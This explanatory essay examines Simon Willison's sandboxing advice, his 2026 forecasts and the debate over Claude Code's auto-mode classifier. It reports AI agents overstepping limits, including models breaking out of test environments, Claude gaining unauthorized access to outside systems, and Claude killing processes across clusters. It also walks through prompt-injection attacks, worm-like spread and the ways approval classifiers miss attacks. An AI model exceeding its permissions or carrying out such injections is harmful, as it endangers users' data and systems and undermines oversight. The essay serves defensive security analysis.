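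Willison said his three projects carried almost no such risk. He had thrown away the first project's container, and the line-counting tool ran inside the browser's sandbox. He had reviewed the Pyodide code because it would run on a machine he meant to keep, and he said he was much more careful with code that had real stakes.

### Shared services and stronger agents

Agents may still influence each other even when each has its own sandbox. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) discusses agents in OpenAI's training and testing systems that left instructions for one another in a shared store of software packages. Agents that read the instructions changed their behavior. Green worries that email, Slack or shared documents could carry such instructions between ordinary users' agents, and that an injection could then spread like a computer worm.

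Willison quoted this passage on his blog. His rule already covers the danger if developers treat text from other agents as untrusted, but that is hard when the shared service exists to let agents work together. Limiting what each agent can access would still reduce the damage, even if it did not stop the spread.

The sandbox itself may also fail. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes a test with GPT 5.6-Cyber whose author concluded that an ordinary virtual machine cannot contain a modern agent skilled at hacking. Anthropic had reported in May that standard isolation software held up across its products, but its own additions failed. Both findings can be true, because a sandbox that holds against an agent doing office work may not hold against one that is trying to break it. As models improve, a hijacked coding agent could become that kind of agent.

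In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three incidents, found in a review of 141,006 test runs, in which Claude gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems. Anthropic's runs had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the tests, even though the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without a connection. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, from tests by the same company. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

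These were hacking tests with the models' usual cyber safeguards switched off, so they are weak evidence of how often a coding agent would attack anyone. But any developer could make Anthropic's mistake. Before leaving an agent alone in YOLO mode, a developer can run a command from inside the sandbox to try to reach a forbidden address, and check that it fails.

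## His 2026 disaster forecast and the dispute over automated approval

In January 2026 Willison made a grim prediction about coding agents and a hopeful one, that the industry would "solve sandboxing" within the year. In *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, Willison (2026) wrote that he never again wanted to run other people's code on his devices outside a sandbox. He thought containers and WebAssembly were already promising but still needed design work to make them easy to use.

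Willison predicted that coding agents were due a "Challenger disaster". He meant a security failure like the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, which followed years of tolerated warning signs.

### The normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalization of deviance" for the way organizations get used to breaking their own safety rules. Before the Challenger disaster, engineers had found damage to the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets after several flights, and each safe return made the damage easier to accept.

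Rehberger applied the idea to AI in an essay that Willison recommended in December 2025. Companies let a model's output trigger actions with real consequences, although they know the model is unreliable and an attacker may be influencing it. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so they relax their checks or drop human oversight. They take the absence of a successful attack as proof that their security works.

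Willison said that he, too, ran agents with almost complete control of his computer, and each time the computer came to no harm he thought "oh, it's fine". The worst case he could imagine was a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself. An attacker would use prompt injection to take over a developer's agent, and the agent would add the worm to every Python or JavaScript package that the developer could publish. The worm could then spread to anyone who installed those packages.

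He also admitted that every six months he had predicted a headline-grabbing prompt injection attack, and that he had been wrong every time. The theory predicts a quiet period before the disaster, so it's easy to excuse those misses. But quiet months would also be expected if the danger were smaller than he thinks, so they should count somewhat against him. The one-year deadline at least made this forecast testable, though he didn't say how much damage would qualify.

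### Willison's own habits

At the Pragmatic Summit in February 2026, Willison said he mostly ran Claude in YOLO mode directly on his Mac because it was so convenient, even though he was "the world's foremost expert on why you shouldn't do that". He took much the same precaution as in 2025 but acknowledged that the practice was still very risky.

By July, Willison was still mostly using YOLO mode and felt "incredibly guilty about it", as he told Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026). Wu asked why he didn't use auto mode, a newer setting in which a second model decides whether an action may go ahead. He said he had been defaulting to it for about three weeks but didn't understand it well enough to know how safe it was.

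His habits are evidence that his advice is hard to follow, though they don't make it wrong. If someone who knows the risks and has tried many of the sandboxes still works without one on his own computer, most developers probably will too.

### How auto mode works

Anthropic released auto mode on 24 March 2026 as an alternative to skipping permissions altogether. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read and search files without a check. It can also edit files inside the project folder without one, since version control lets the user review the changes. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, first go to a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block them. At launch the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, even if the user had chosen a different model for the agent.

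The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations so that they cannot lead the classifier to approve a bad command. It also leaves out the tool results, which is where an attacker's text would be. In the earlier README example, the classifier would receive the request for a map and the command that sends environment variables to an unfamiliar address, but not the README. It should block the command because the user didn't ask for it. A separate filter scans the tool results and warns the agent about anything that looks like an injection.

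The classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and blocks uncertain cases. The second uses longer reasoning to review only the actions that the first flagged. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the second stage reduced the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%.

Adding the second stage also makes the classifier miss more unauthorized actions. In Anthropic's test of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, the first stage alone missed 6.6%, and the two stages together missed 17%. Because the sample is small, the true rate for the two stages together could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change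 has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Auto mode can also let a command out of the sandbox. Shihipar explained that when a command needs a network connection the sandbox forbids, auto mode can allow it if it judges that the request makes sense. Willison said he hadn't realized this. It weakens the sandbox as he understands it, because a model can now override the restrictions.

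### Willison's objection and Anthropic's reply

On the day of the release, Willison (2026) wrote that he was still unconvinced by AI-based protections against prompt injection because they are "non-deterministic by nature". He wanted a sandbox by default, with fixed limits on files and network connections. He also found a gap in auto mode's standard rules, which let the agent install any package the project already listed. If the project doesn't specify an exact version, the agent may install a malicious new one. An attack on the Python package LiteLLM had demonstrated the danger that morning.

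Making the classifier give the same answer to the same input every time would not solve the problem, though, because an attacker who found an input that got through could then use it reliably. The advantage of a sandbox is that its rules don't depend on how reasonable a request looks. Willison came closer to this point in June, when he praised OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which limits the network requests ChatGPT can make. He liked that its limits did not rely on AI systems, which a clever attack could subvert.

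Wu replied that auto mode worked, that almost everyone at Anthropic used it, and that the company had hired outside testers to trick it and had "pretty much mitigated every attack". Wu said the risk of prompt injection and exfiltration was far lower than with an average human reviewer, but didn't claim that auto mode caught everything. Shihipar called it part of a "Swiss cheese" defense, in which several imperfect layers catch what the others miss.

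Wu and Willison could both be right, because Wu was comparing auto mode with a person clicking through prompts and Willison was comparing it with a sandbox. Anthropic objects that sandboxes are safe but take a lot of upkeep. Users have to configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. Willison's own habits suggest that this objection has some merit.

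### The August evidence

On 7 August Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, and published the tests Wu had promised. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the largest test, in which 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command.

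Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused six that auto mode allowed, and the remaining 110 got past both. Adding the testers' reviews to auto mode would therefore have raised the share of blocked commands only from 89% to just under 90%.

The testers had less reason to be careful than developers working on their own projects. But their refusal rate also fell during a session, from about 17% of the dangerous commands early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which fits Willison's complaint about constant approvals. Anthropic's usage data suggests that people do think about bigger decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, but only 3% of individual permission requests.

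Many users had also given up most of the protection of approval prompts. In June 2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in YOLO mode, and almost half of active command-line users had created a rule that approved some shell commands in advance. Most of those rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything. Auto mode is a clear improvement for these users, and it ignores the broad rules while it is on.

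Willison (2026) agreed that auto mode was better than asking people to approve everything, but pointed out that it would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands run. He was also more worried about prompt injection than accidents, and the study with paid testers did not test prompt injection.

### What zero in 720 can show

Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test 72 scenarios in which an agent encountered hidden instructions to do something harmful and irreversible, such as sending out sensitive data. The company ran each scenario ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Shihipar joked on Twitter that Anthropic should have called its post "defeating the lethal trifecta".

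If all 720 attempts are independent and have the same chance p of success, the chance that none succeeds is (1 − p)⁷²⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.42%. By the usual 95% standard, the result would rule out any higher success rate.

However, the attempts were not independent, because the ten runs of each scenario repeat the same attack. If those ten runs always had the same outcome, the test would amount to only 72 attempts, and the limit would rise to about 4.1%. The real figure is probably in between. If the correlation between runs of the same scenario were 0.5, the test would be equivalent to about 131 independent attempts (720 / (1 + 9 × 0.5)), and the limit would be about 2.3%.

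Even the 4.1% limit applies only to attacks like the ones tested, and these 72 were tuned to defeat an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. A real attacker can tune an attack against the current model with auto mode on, keep the version that works and use it on many people.

The test also gives little evidence of how much auto mode itself contributed, because Claude resisted almost all of these attacks without it. In YOLO mode, without auto mode, the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, or about two successes in 2,160 attempts if each of the three models faced all 720.

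Results for OpenAI's Codex are better evidence that automated approval can help. The same attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, OpenAI's similar feature. OpenAI has since released a new version, which may do better.

Anthropic's classifier did worse in a test by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, looking for ones that the classifier would miss. Anthropic improved the classifier in response, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that these attacks were deliberately extreme and that 7% is not the miss rate in ordinary use. But an attacker would also look for auto mode's weak points, so this figure is more relevant to Willison's main worry than zero in 720.

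Willison said he would love to believe that Anthropic had solved the problem, but wanted more independent confirmation. He gave the example of a package whose instructions tell developers to download a helper program before running the tests. If the helper is malicious, it can steal everything it can access, and he did not see how any version of auto mode could prevent that. The command looks like normal setup work, and the harm is in code that the classifier has not seen. A sandbox would not detect that the helper is malicious either, but it could limit what the helper can access.

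Later that month Willison (2026) shared Rehberger's report of an attack on auto mode that worked in most of a small number of trials. He then noted that the attack was not a classic prompt injection. He agreed with Rehberger that an agent exposed to attackers is safe only in a sandbox.

Anthropic's reply to Rehberger was close to Willison's view. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Anthropic described auto mode as a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier and said the real boundary was operating-system isolation combined with network control. Anthropic still went ahead with the new default. By 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan.

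### Imperfect detectors and imperfect sandboxes

Willison seems to apply a double standard. He says a filter that stops 99% of attacks has failed, yet he recommends containers, which should also fail by that standard because programs have escaped from them.

Willison can reply that detectors and containers fail in different ways. An attacker can get past a detector by finding the right wording or a harmless-looking command, and can keep trying variations. Wording doesn't affect a container, so to escape one the attacker needs a mistake in its configuration or a flaw in the software that enforces it. Such flaws are harder to find, and a fix stops the same attack on every updated machine.

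A sandbox also limits the damage when other defenses fail. If auto mode wrongly approves a command on an ordinary laptop, the command can reach everything the user can. In a container that holds one public project and no passwords, the same mistake does little harm. This makes his position more consistent than his remark about 99% suggests. He can accept an imperfect defense when its failure would do little harm, and in June he advised avoiding systems where an injection could do irreversible damage.

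This reply is weak because a useful sandbox needs openings, and an attacker can trick the agent into misusing them. In July Willison described a case involving Claude's ordinary chat product. A fixed rule stopped Claude from visiting web addresses that an attacker had told it to construct, but let it follow links on pages it had already opened. Ayush Paul built a website whose links led Claude, without breaking the rule, to reveal a user's name, home city and employer through the pages it chose to visit. Anthropic closed the gap.

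Fixed limits also cannot block bad uses of access while allowing good ones. Anthropic reports that auto mode stopped Claude from killing processes across about two thousand pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs its programs. Claude had also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress. An engineer who manages a cluster may have to give an agent this kind of access, and a sandbox that allows it would not prevent the same mistake.

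The evaluation incidents of July 2026 suggest that sandbox escapes may also become more common. That possibility justifies keeping valuable secrets out of a sandbox, but not relying on the classifier alone.

Auto mode's classifier and a container work best together. Anthropic's *permission modes*, a page of the Claude Code documentation, treats them as separate controls, so a developer can use auto mode inside a container. The container limits what a missed attack can reach, and the classifier may catch a harmful action that the container allows. But if the classifier can also approve exits from the sandbox, one wrong decision can defeat both. For work with valuable secrets, auto mode should not be able to change the outer limits.

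### The predictions by December 2026

Willison does not appear to have said by early December whether either prediction was right. In May he wrote of the "challenger disaster that we still haven't seen". In July he revisited some of his January predictions on the same podcast, but he didn't say in his post about the episode how accurate they were proving. In August he hoped the end of the year would prove him wrong.

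The closest thing to the disaster Willison forecast may have come in early 2026. The developers of Cline, a coding agent, used Claude Code to sort incoming bug reports. Adnan Khan found that anyone could take control of Claude Code through the title of a report, and then reach the credentials used to publish new versions of Cline. Cline's developers did not act promptly on his warning, and an anonymous attacker published an altered version. It only installed another agent, OpenClaw, on users' computers, but the attacker could have included much more harmful code.

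In July Håkon Måløy demonstrated a self-copying prompt injection in Microsoft Word. Hidden instructions in one document led Microsoft's Copilot assistant to copy them into the next, which could then pass them on. The worm Willison described would copy itself and spread through software packages. Måløy's injection did not involve packages, and the Cline attack spread through one without copying itself. With a few weeks left in the year, Willison's disaster forecast looked likely to fail again, though these cases make it more plausible than his record suggests.

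Sandboxing improved during the year and developers had more products to choose from, but it was not solved by the standard Willison set in January, when he called for sandboxes easy enough for everyday use. He was still exploring new ways to sandbox agents' code when he announced his external sandboxes in November.
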